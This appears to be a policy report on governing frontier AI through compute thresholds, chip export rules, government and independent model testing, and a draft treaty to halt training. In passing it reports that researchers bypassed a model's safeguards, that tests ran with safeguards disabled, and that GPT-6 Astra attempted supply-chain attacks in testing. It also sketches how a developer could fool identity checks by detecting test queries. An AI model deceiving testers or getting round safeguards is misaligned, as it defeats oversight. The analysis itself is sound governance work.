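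The second American rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, went much further than reporting. BIS published it in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It limited chips rather than training runs, and it measured them by total processing performance. This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is about 15,800 (989 × 16).

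Under the rule, exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. Eighteen close allies had broad exemptions, while exporters could expect refusal for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Most other countries each had a default allowance of 790 million units through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies that met American security conditions could exceed that allowance.

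A country that put its whole allowance into one cluster could have done a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 58 days, at the utilisation assumed earlier. The allowance would have limited how many such runs a country could do, and how soon, but would not have prevented any particular run. It would, however, have let officials in Washington decide how fast most of the world could add AI hardware, and tighten the limit later by changing a number, though they would have had no control over chips already delivered.

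Most of the rule was due to apply from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The department kept the performance measure, which BIS already used to decide which chip exports to China to restrict. It also kept the licensing staff and procedures on which the remote access rule of November 2026 also depends.

### Whether the count produced the power

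European legislators used one law, passed after a public debate, to adopt both the compute threshold and the power to withdraw a model, so officials never had an enforcement capacity that the law had not yet authorised. This doesn't fit the sceptics' account, in which the tool for checking comes first and its coercive use later.

The EU could have written a power to recall AI models without counting operations. Recall has a longer history in European product law, under which authorities take dangerous toys and appliances off the market. Some of the developers' procedural rights in the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* come from a 2019 regulation on market surveillance of products. The power the EU did write appears to reach models below the threshold.

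Sceptics have a better case that the powers may grow within the law. The Commission could lower the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member states' governments object. Draft procedural rules would let it inspect a model's weights and hosting infrastructure as well as its source code, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that another provision would let each of six investigative steps restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to ten years in all. Officials can defend each change as a detail of powers that legislators already granted, but together such changes can make a power much easier to use. Far fewer people follow them than followed the debate over the Act itself.

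The American reporting duty is even weaker evidence for the sceptics, because it ended before it led to anything. It also casts doubt on their premise about cost, which is plausible for off-switches in chips but much less so for compute counts, since a developer can work out in an afternoon how much compute it used. The Commerce Department also did not need the reporting duty for its June 2026 order against Anthropic, which came seventeen months after the duty had ended.

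The history of the chip performance measure supports the sceptics better. BIS applied such a measure to exports to China in October 2022, extended the controls to more than 40 other countries a year later, and by January 2025 had written a rule for nearly the whole world. The existing measure and procedures made each extension easier to write. But the measure was an enforcement tool from the beginning, so its growth shows how licensing can spread and is weaker evidence on whether a tool built only for checking will turn into licensing. The retreat of May 2025 also shows that a new government can undo an expansion, at least before companies and other countries have adapted to it.

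### What a training count misses

Regulators use compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are hard to measure directly. Compute is becoming a less reliable proxy.

Better algorithms are one cause. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years and would fall below the European threshold soon after, even though its abilities and any danger from them would be the same.

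As Sastry and colleagues warned, growing compute use brings more of the industry above a fixed threshold. A regulator can raise the threshold in response, but will then miss more of the efficient models that may be dangerous, so no single figure solves both problems. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the figure when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary.

Another problem is that heavy computation at run time can improve a model's results without changing its training count. Many models now work through hard problems at length before answering, and do better with more time. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. A model with 400 billion parameters therefore uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations on an answer of 1,000 tokens, and 10,000 times as many if it first produces ten million tokens of reasoning. The AI Act counts only work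 done before deployment, so a model's count gives little sign of the abilities a user can get from it by using much more computation at run time.

This limits what any government could achieve by controlling training alone. Even if it blocked every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, developers could still get more out of their existing models by running them for longer or in larger numbers. To limit that, officials would have to measure ordinary use as well. The meters in licensed chips could do this, but they would then cover the work of everyone who uses a data centre. The weakness of training counts thus gives governments a reason to want more intrusive tools. This is a stronger argument for the sceptics than anything officials have done with the counts so far.

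The AI Act's less intrusive answer is to let the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the factors the Commission must consider, beginning with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the compute used. The list also includes how widely people use the model, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

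Designation should keep the law useful as compute counts become less informative, but it is harder for developers to predict. They can calculate in advance whether a training run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas designation depends on how the Commission weighs a list of factors. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer that wants its designation reassessed must wait six months and produce new evidence.

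## Government and independent testing of frontier models

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and testing the finished model is a better one. British and American officials have tested frontier models, the most capable of their time, since 2024, while the European Commission has yet to announce any tests. The British and American tests are done by agreement with the developers, and neither country's testing office can order a company to hand over a model or keep one off the market. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI held back a model at the US government's request while officials tested it.

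### From access to a decision

A pre-deployment evaluation has five steps, and the same party does not control them all.

1. The developer gives the tester access to the model, often over a connection to the developer's own machines. It may also supply a version with the safeguards switched off, or the reasoning the model writes before it answers.
2. The tester runs tests, such as asking the model to break into a simulated company network. The two sides usually agree on the subject beforehand. OpenAI describes its outside evaluations as open-ended work in which teams apply their own methods.
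3. Somebody compares the results with a danger level. Most often this is the developer, using levels it wrote itself.
4. The tester writes a report, and its agreement with the developer determines how much the public may read.
5. The developer decides whether to release the model, add safeguards first or wait.

A legal right to test would require the company to give testers access to the model, but the company could still release it right after the tests, whatever the results. Testers would gain the power to block a release if the company had to wait for their approval.

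Deadlines affect how easily officials can block a model. If a company may go ahead after 30 days unless officials object, they have to find a reason within that time. If the company needs their written clearance, an understaffed office can hold up a model just by not processing the request, much as a chip with an expiring licence stops working when nobody renews it.

### The institutes and their network

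The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It is a research organisation inside the technology ministry, and no act of Parliament lets it demand access to a model. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a law that would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. Three months later, ministers changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute and moved its focus towards crime and national security.

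The American institute began under President Biden as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and standards but does not regulate. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and added the task of resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

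By November 2026 the US centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has stopped publishing its research. One director lasted days and the next a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

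Nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not among them. The network aims to develop common testing methods but cannot bind its members. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in procedure could change the results. In December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

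### Two releases in the summer of 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. Both steps are voluntary. According to The Next Web, a draft that Trump rejected on 21 May would have required a 90-day review.

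Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. White House officials have cited it to deny that they license models. But like the kill-switch clause in the Chip Security Act, it does not create a new power, nor does it bar officials from using one they already have. Another clause preserves every authority agencies hold by law. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those authorities to issue its order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

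That order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, not a failed government test. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that before the launch it had worked with the US government, the British institute and others to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total.

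The government did not publish the order or its reasons. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the order most likely rested on a 2018 export law, which allows officials to issue such orders by letter for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Officials do not have to test a model before they send such a letter.

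Testing mattered more to the models' return. CAISI examined Fable's old and new safeguards, and its researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also promised the government more access to future models before their broad release. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote in a post that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

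OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a clearer case of a release that waited for tests. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. The company opposed this kind of process as a "long-term default", according to Fortune (2026). CAISI then ran additional tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source said the administration had approved a broad launch, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI announced one for 9 July. A White House official disputed that account, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing.

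The official was probably right legally, since nobody cited an authority for the delay of about two weeks and OpenAI could in principle have refused. But a voluntary test is hard to refuse when the government asking for it can also withdraw the product. OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department take a competitor's models off the market with a letter, and Lutnick had discussed GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the day before news of the limits broke. Fear of a similar letter cannot fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, however, because Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the order to Anthropic.

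The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework promised in the June order. It did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

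Later that month the administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British institute until the administration had taken steps to secure American systems, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. British officials had no legal means to require developers to submit models. When submission is voluntary, a tester's access can depend on the government of the country where the developer is based.

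### The December 2026 cyber tests

The British institute did obtain OpenAI's newest models. On 1 December it published tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is the hardest it has built. Earlier test networks had a deliberately planted way in. According to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers of Zero Energy reviewed the network's security and planted no way in, so a model had to find its own.

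Both models broke into the network on every completed run without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April, the best result on an easier network was three successes in ten attempts, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

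The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore measure what the models can do without restraints. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes clear that a customer using the public version would encounter the safeguards.

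The institute considered that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models. As OpenAI defines the level, a model can reach it in either of two ways:

- It finds and exploits zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of all severity levels in many well-protected, real and critical systems without human help.
- It devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

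The Zero Energy tests are mainly relevant to the second. They are good evidence for it, though one undefended simulation is a small sample of the targets OpenAI's definition covers.

OpenAI defined the danger level, judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached it and released the model anyway, with safeguards. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Gooding) describes it as the company's first model at that level. The institute's results appeared after the release and did not halt sales. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. The advice was for potential victims of an attack, who can act on a test result without any new law.

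### Assessors inside the companies

Private evaluators have recently gained more access to frontier models than most outsiders have had. METR, an American nonprofit, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

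In October, Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, which sounds narrower than METR's position at Anthropic. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. A request is weaker than a veto, but even a short delay could matter because a warning is much less useful after the launch.

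Redaction is harder for outsiders to judge because they cannot see what is missing. METR addresses this in its report on the pilot by stating that, except where noted, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. When METR (2026) revised its review of an Anthropic risk report, it published both versions with an appendix on the differences.

METR has access like a bank examiner's but lacks the same power. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change its conduct. METR has no authority over whether a company releases a model, though its findings can embarrass the company and may influence customers, investors or legislators.

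### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

A test result applies to one version of a model, and developers keep changing their models. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview before the model's release and then received a newer version that performed better, according to a later post by the institute. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside testers both early versions of o3 and the final candidates for launch.

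Products with identical weights can also differ greatly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. A state that wants to rely on another state's test therefore has to check that both the weights and the software around them match what was tested. It could use a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the weights.

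1. Before the tests, the developer calculates hashes of the weights and the safeguards and gives them to both governments.
2. The testers load the model on a machine that recalculates the hashes, which confirms that they are testing the declared version.
3. After release, the servers that answer customers recalculate the hashes at random times and sign the results, using the kind of attestation hardware already proposed for AI chips.
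4. An inspector compares the signed hashes with the originals.

A harmless fix changes the hash just as a dangerous new ability does, so the two governments would have to agree on which changes require a new test.

A checker without access to the servers could instead compare the public service's answers with those of the tested copy. Suppose a substitute model would answer 2% of questions in a recognisably different way. With 200 random questions, the chance of seeing at least one difference is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The checker would need more questions in practice, since a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. The questions would also have to look ordinary and come from ordinary accounts. Otherwise the developer could send the checker's questions to the tested model and everyone else's to another, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner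 during them.

Checks like these would make shared tests usable in an agreement. Suppose the United States and China promise not to release any model above a certain level of hacking ability, and an American model passes a test both sides designed. From the test alone, China learns only how one copy performed on one day. An identity check would also let China confirm that American servers still run the version that passed, without receiving the weights.

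The check would not reveal a model that a developer never submitted, or an ability that a model concealed during the test. It also requires a government to give a rival's experts access to its companies' best models. The US government has reportedly been reluctant to share them promptly even with Britain, a close ally, which suggests that securing access may be harder than the cryptography.

### How easy a law would be to write

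Evaluators can inform and publicise, but they cannot halt a model's release. That requires the developer to keep a commitment it has made or a government to use a law. Sceptics can accept this but argue that a trusted test makes such a law easy to write.

The reply is somewhat persuasive. A law against releasing dangerous models needs a definition of such models, a test, an office to run the test and a rule that developers must wait for the result before release. Trump's June order provides for the first three, so a later Congress could add the fourth in a sentence. Some developers might welcome such a rule. While objecting to the order against Fable, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

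But drafting has not been the main obstacle. Britain had a respected institute and a minister who promised to make testing agreements binding, but nearly two years later companies could still withhold their models. Trump cancelled the signing of the May draft because he thought the order might weaken America's lead in AI. An existing test also saves a government less time than an existing chip feature would. A determined legislature could probably build another centre like the small American one in a year or two, whereas new on-chip controls would take much longer.

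Events in the summer of 2026 support a different version of the sceptics' argument, one that requires no new law. The government already had broad power under export law, and the testing centre gave it a way to decide when to relent. Together, this power and the centre worked somewhat like a licence for Fable 5, although the centre alone could not have stopped anything.

A proper statute might then restrain officials by requiring them to state a danger level in advance and show that a model exceeded it. Anthropic, by contrast, received a letter without specific details of the concern. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to rely on trust in institutions to accept AI's high-stakes outputs when verifiable evidence could support them. Congress could hold the testers to the same standard. The NSA's benchmark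 would not currently meet it, because a developer cannot publicly dispute a classified threshold.

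## A draft treaty to halt frontier training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt frontier AI training worldwide, possibly for decades. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, drafted it. They define superintelligence as AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. They expect companies to build it before anyone knows how to control it, and they think human extinction could follow. They admit that the political will for a treaty does not exist yet, but MIRI has kept promoting the idea. Its *Summary* (2026), published in May, calls catastrophe the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods.

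The draft combines chip registers, compute thresholds, inspections and on-chip controls in one system. Its designers say openly that they want a way to stop AI development, so the remaining questions are how much existing tools would contribute and who would control the system.

### The limits on training

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. The two countries would form its Executive Council, at least at first, and each could veto any decision. A Coalition Technical Body would run the treaty from day to day.

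The treaty would let anyone train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without approval. It would require approval for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and ban training above 10²⁴, except for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The upper limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used about 38 times the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, and because better algorithms will get more out of the same computation.

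Before a training run in the middle band starts, the developer must hand over its training code and give the technical body supervised access to its data. It may use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, must then approve the run in writing. Either can refuse, and the draft does not limit the grounds for refusal. A Brazilian company that wanted to use 100 H100s for twelve days would need both inspectors' approval.

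### Gathering the chips

Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to sit in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. The figure follows from the limits on training:

1. With low-precision numbers and 50% utilisation, an H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶.
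2. They reach 10²² FLOP in about 630,000 seconds, or a week.
3. They need a hundred times as long, about two years, to reach 10²⁴.

Somebody with an undeclared cluster of the largest permitted size could therefore easily exceed the lower limit, but would need a very long time to exceed the upper one.

Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under monitoring, while owners of small clusters would move their chips into bigger facilities and use them remotely. The treaty text gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, but an appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

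Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members, which would give other countries a strong reason to join.

Inside the declared sites, the technical body could use inspectors, cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work. Its methods also include remote deactivation, which would let the Executive Council disable chips "if compliance cannot be verified". If no method gave enough assurance, operators would have to switch the chips off. In either case, as with an expired chip licence, an operator could lose the use of its chips without anyone showing that it had broken a rule.

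### Research, inspections and force

Better algorithms would soon undermine a fixed limit on computation, so the treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Members could not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body classed as prohibited. Officials would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

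This part of the treaty would govern what people may study, and the technical body could change the limits as the field changed. It is not a natural extension of chip registers or location checks.

A member that suspected another of cheating could request an inspection, and the suspected state would have 24 hours to grant access. But the Executive Council would first have to agree by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The two countries would rely heavily on their own spies and satellites to check each other's compliance.

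Penalties start with extra monitoring, sanctions and the surrender of hardware. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence could sabotage a project, seize its chips or attack a data centre, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The definitions make this easier to justify because anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. An unauthorised run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore, in principle, count as a threat to everyone's survival. Any attack must still be necessary and proportionate, and the Executive Council reviews it afterwards.

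### What exists and what is missing

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, grades the tools that a halt would need. A "high" grade means that no technological obstacle remains, and a "low" grade means that no working prototype exists. The table applies these grades to the draft treaty.

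| Part of the treaty | Technical readiness in 2025 | What states would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | High for setting a threshold | A law in every member state |
| Consolidation of existing chips | High for shipment records and inspections, medium for centralising the chips | Power to compel private owners |
| Tracking of new chips | High for shipment records, low for location checks built into chips | Consent from the few countries that make chips and chipmaking machines |
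| Checks on how chips are used | High for inspectors and cameras, low for on-chip monitoring | Consent to foreign inspectors in data centres |
| Limits on research | High for tracking researchers, medium for defining what to ban | New law on what people may study and publish |
| Inspection of suspected sites | High | Agreement between Washington and Beijing each time |
| Sabotage and attack | Not graded | Willingness to use force |

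The grade for location checks now looks too low, since engineers have demonstrated timed checks on H100s. Otherwise, the methods that are ready still rely on people and paperwork, while most of those that are not ready would let officials control chips remotely.

Existing programmes would supply only part of what the treaty needs. Nvidia's required software and the record proposed in the Chip Security Act cover chips outside the United States, but most AI chips are inside it. Developers that sell in Europe already count their training compute, which would help with the ban but doesn't oblige anyone to stop training. The largest gaps are legal. For example, the draft suggests that the US government could take chips under the Fifth Amendment, which lets it seize private property for public use if it pays compensation. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that halting measures would mean a "significant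 expansion of international governmental authority".

### Why supporters want the capacity early

Supporters think governments should start building the means to carry out a halt before they agree to one. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett argues that the infrastructure for slowing or steering AI is largely the same as the infrastructure for halting it. To be confident that developers are using a required safety technique, a government must know who is training large models and what their chips are doing. It would need the same information to stop the training. Barnett makes an exception for governments that would accept less assurance, for instance by relying on lawsuits or on companies' own reports.

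This is close to the sceptics' premise that information about AI development provides a means of influencing it. Supporters and critics agree that this capacity would exist but disagree about whether it is desirable. Barnett recommends tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing monitoring tools and opening talks with China, and calls these steps "initial infrastructure that would make restraint possible".

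Barnett says governments could require new chips to prove their location "in order to function", a recommendation that goes further than the word "initial" suggests. Such a chip would stop working if it could not show that it was in an approved place. Nvidia's software cannot disable a chip in this way, and the drafters of the Chip Security Act disclaimed that power.

The case for acting early is that governments may lose the ability to halt AI development if they wait. Nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once they are public, and a company that keeps them private cannot prove to a rival state that it has deleted every copy. Chips may also spread to so many owners that officials cannot find enough of them. Nobody knows in advance when any of these changes will go too far for a halt to work. Governments would lose fairly little by building an off-switch they never use. *AI Governance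 to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) states that it should be uncontroversial for humanity to be able to stop AI development if it decides to.

The critic answers that one or two governments, rather than "humanity", will hold the switch, and that they may act out of fear of their opponents as easily as fear of AI. Barnett lists fifteen ways states could lose the option of restraint and grades how hard each would be to reverse, but does not ask how hard the tools of restraint would be to dismantle. A sceptic would also want the tools graded this way, because a register of chips is easy to delete, whereas a lock built into millions of chips would last as long as the chips.

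Supporters rate this danger differently. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher rated the risk of "bad lock-in", such as a permanent authoritarian regime, as medium for both their off-switch plan and light regulation. They rated it high only for a US government race for AI dominance. Six months later, the draft treaty they both helped write said that the default path carried a far greater risk of authoritarianism than a halt, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. But the drafters mainly fear that nobody could control it, in which case those few people would not hold the power either.

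The draft also describes one path from voluntary measures to the full treaty. The United States and China first share information, then give notice of large training runs, then test ways to check each other's chips, and finally accept binding limits. Sceptics predict this kind of progression and suspect that supporters will hide it. The drafters have published theirs, though they call it a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The two countries are unlikely to slide into binding limits unnoticed, because each stage would need fresh agreement between rival governments. Such a slide is easier to imagine inside one country, where a single government could take each step.

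Other supporters have designed the whole system from the outset to stop training. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" made of registers of chips, export controls, licences and limits built into the chips. They define verification and enforcement as separate functions, much as a tax audit differs from the tax that an employer withholds from wages, but they want both in place together so that dangerous training becomes technically infeasible as well as illegal. The controls would also apply to honest developers, just as employers withhold tax from workers who would have paid on time.

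### How much of the hardware anyone can find

Officials can enforce a halt only on the chips they know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the task into three parts: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. It concludes that the search for undeclared chips would fail first.

Researchers at Epoch AI used public data to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. But the facilities they had identified held only 15% of the chips, partly because they looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could fill a hundred clusters of 10,000.

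Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open-source project, whose software found every site above that level and missed four below it. A site of that size needs large cooling equipment, which is unusual for a fairly small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A data centre a tenth of that size can use the same kind of cooling units as a supermarket or hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Intelligence agencies may do better than the open-source project, but an owner who tried to hide a site might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

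Whether that matters depends on the treaty's limit. Two other proposals would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. The table assumes, as the draft treaty does, that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Size of cluster (H100s) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Visible to satellites, if not disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Yes |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Usually |
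| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Seldom |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | No |

With a limit of 10²⁷, a cheat who wanted results within a year or two would need a site that satellites can probably see, but with a limit of 10²⁴, a thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building could break the treaty in under two weeks. Lower limits complicate the other two tasks much less, because inspectors can check each known chip separately and only a few factories make new ones.

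As algorithms improve, the treaty would have to lower its computation limit to keep blocking equally capable models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, which would require cutting the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ after about two years. Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold a year, which would require the same cut after about seven months. The restrictions on research are meant to slow these improvements.

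These limits both weaken and support the sceptics' argument. Officials could not shut down every AI chip, and the halt would affect large, law-abiding companies most. But each gap also gives officials a reason to search more widely. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for traffic that indicates training across scattered sites. Scher and colleagues suggest sting operations against chip dealers, and would consider bundling location tracking with essential security updates so that more owners install it. Owners who declined would leave their chips open to attack. Officials acting in good faith could take all these steps simply to enforce a treaty that sets a low limit.

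### Compared with cutting the power

A government does not need any of these tools to close the large data centres on its own soil. It knows where they are, and it can order a utility to disconnect them or send police to seize them. The order might need an emergency law and might face a court challenge, but Barnett and colleagues describe shutting down AI systems as technically fairly straightforward while the systems remain in data centres. Governments therefore already have, in a crude form, much of the domestic capacity that sceptics fear.

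The American government cannot disconnect a data centre in China without attacking it. It would also gain little by closing only its own, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The two countries could solve this without new technology if each switched off its own chips and let the other's inspectors confirm it, which Barnett calls a last resort. This would not let either country switch off the other's chips, which would require remote deactivation.

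Cutting a data centre's power stops harmless work as well as training. The draft treaty would stop developers from training new models but let people keep using existing ones. One way to do this is to connect the chips with slow cables, because current training methods need to move far more data between chips than running a model does. The cables limit training without letting anyone read customers' work.

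The distinction between training and use protects people only while existing models are safe to run, as Scher and colleagues thought they were when they wrote the draft. If a developer trains a model that can do catastrophic harm, they say, governments will have to control its use as well, by more invasive means. Officials would also have to monitor much smaller clusters, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it rates "Critical" for cyberattacks. Its safeguards may be enough, and the treaty does not use OpenAI's rating as its test. But a treaty signed in December 2026 would probably need more monitoring of ordinary use than its drafters planned for in 2025.

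Selectivity also determines how long a halt can last. A complete shutdown would deprive businesses and the public of AI, so political pressure to end it would grow quickly. If existing services kept running, most people would have little reason to object, and governments could keep the halt in place for decades.

### Whether a selective halt is safer

A selective halt does less immediate harm than a blunt one because hospitals and businesses keep their software. But it also provokes less opposition, so a leader with bad motives could use it more often and do more damage over time.

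The draft treaty's approval process could be used selectively, unlike a ban above a fixed amount of computation, which applies to everyone, or a slow cable, which works the same way whether its owner supports or opposes the government. Each of the two inspectors can refuse a run, so either government alone could block a company it disfavours, though approving a favoured one would take both. An American administration, for example, could stop an American start-up's run by having its own inspector withhold a signature. Member states can raise disputes under the treaty, but the draft gives the start-up no appeal. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* warns in general terms that whoever runs such controls will hold great power, and the approval clause would give each government some of that power.

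Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the system, and suggest shared control, narrow powers and openness as safeguards. A stronger safeguard would require the technical body to approve any run that met published conditions, with a right of appeal to an independent court. The body would still learn about medium-sized runs, which it needs to do to notice when algorithms are improving. But it would be less able to stop a run that met every condition and still looked dangerous, which is a serious loss for people who think one mistake could end humanity. People who think the risk is lower should want the stronger safeguard.

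### How a halt would end

The draft names some conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and broad agreement that the methods work, but none of these appears in the treaty's articles. Under the articles, the treaty lasts indefinitely, and members review it every three years. The United States and China would both have to agree to any change, so either could keep the halt in place even if every other member wanted to end it.

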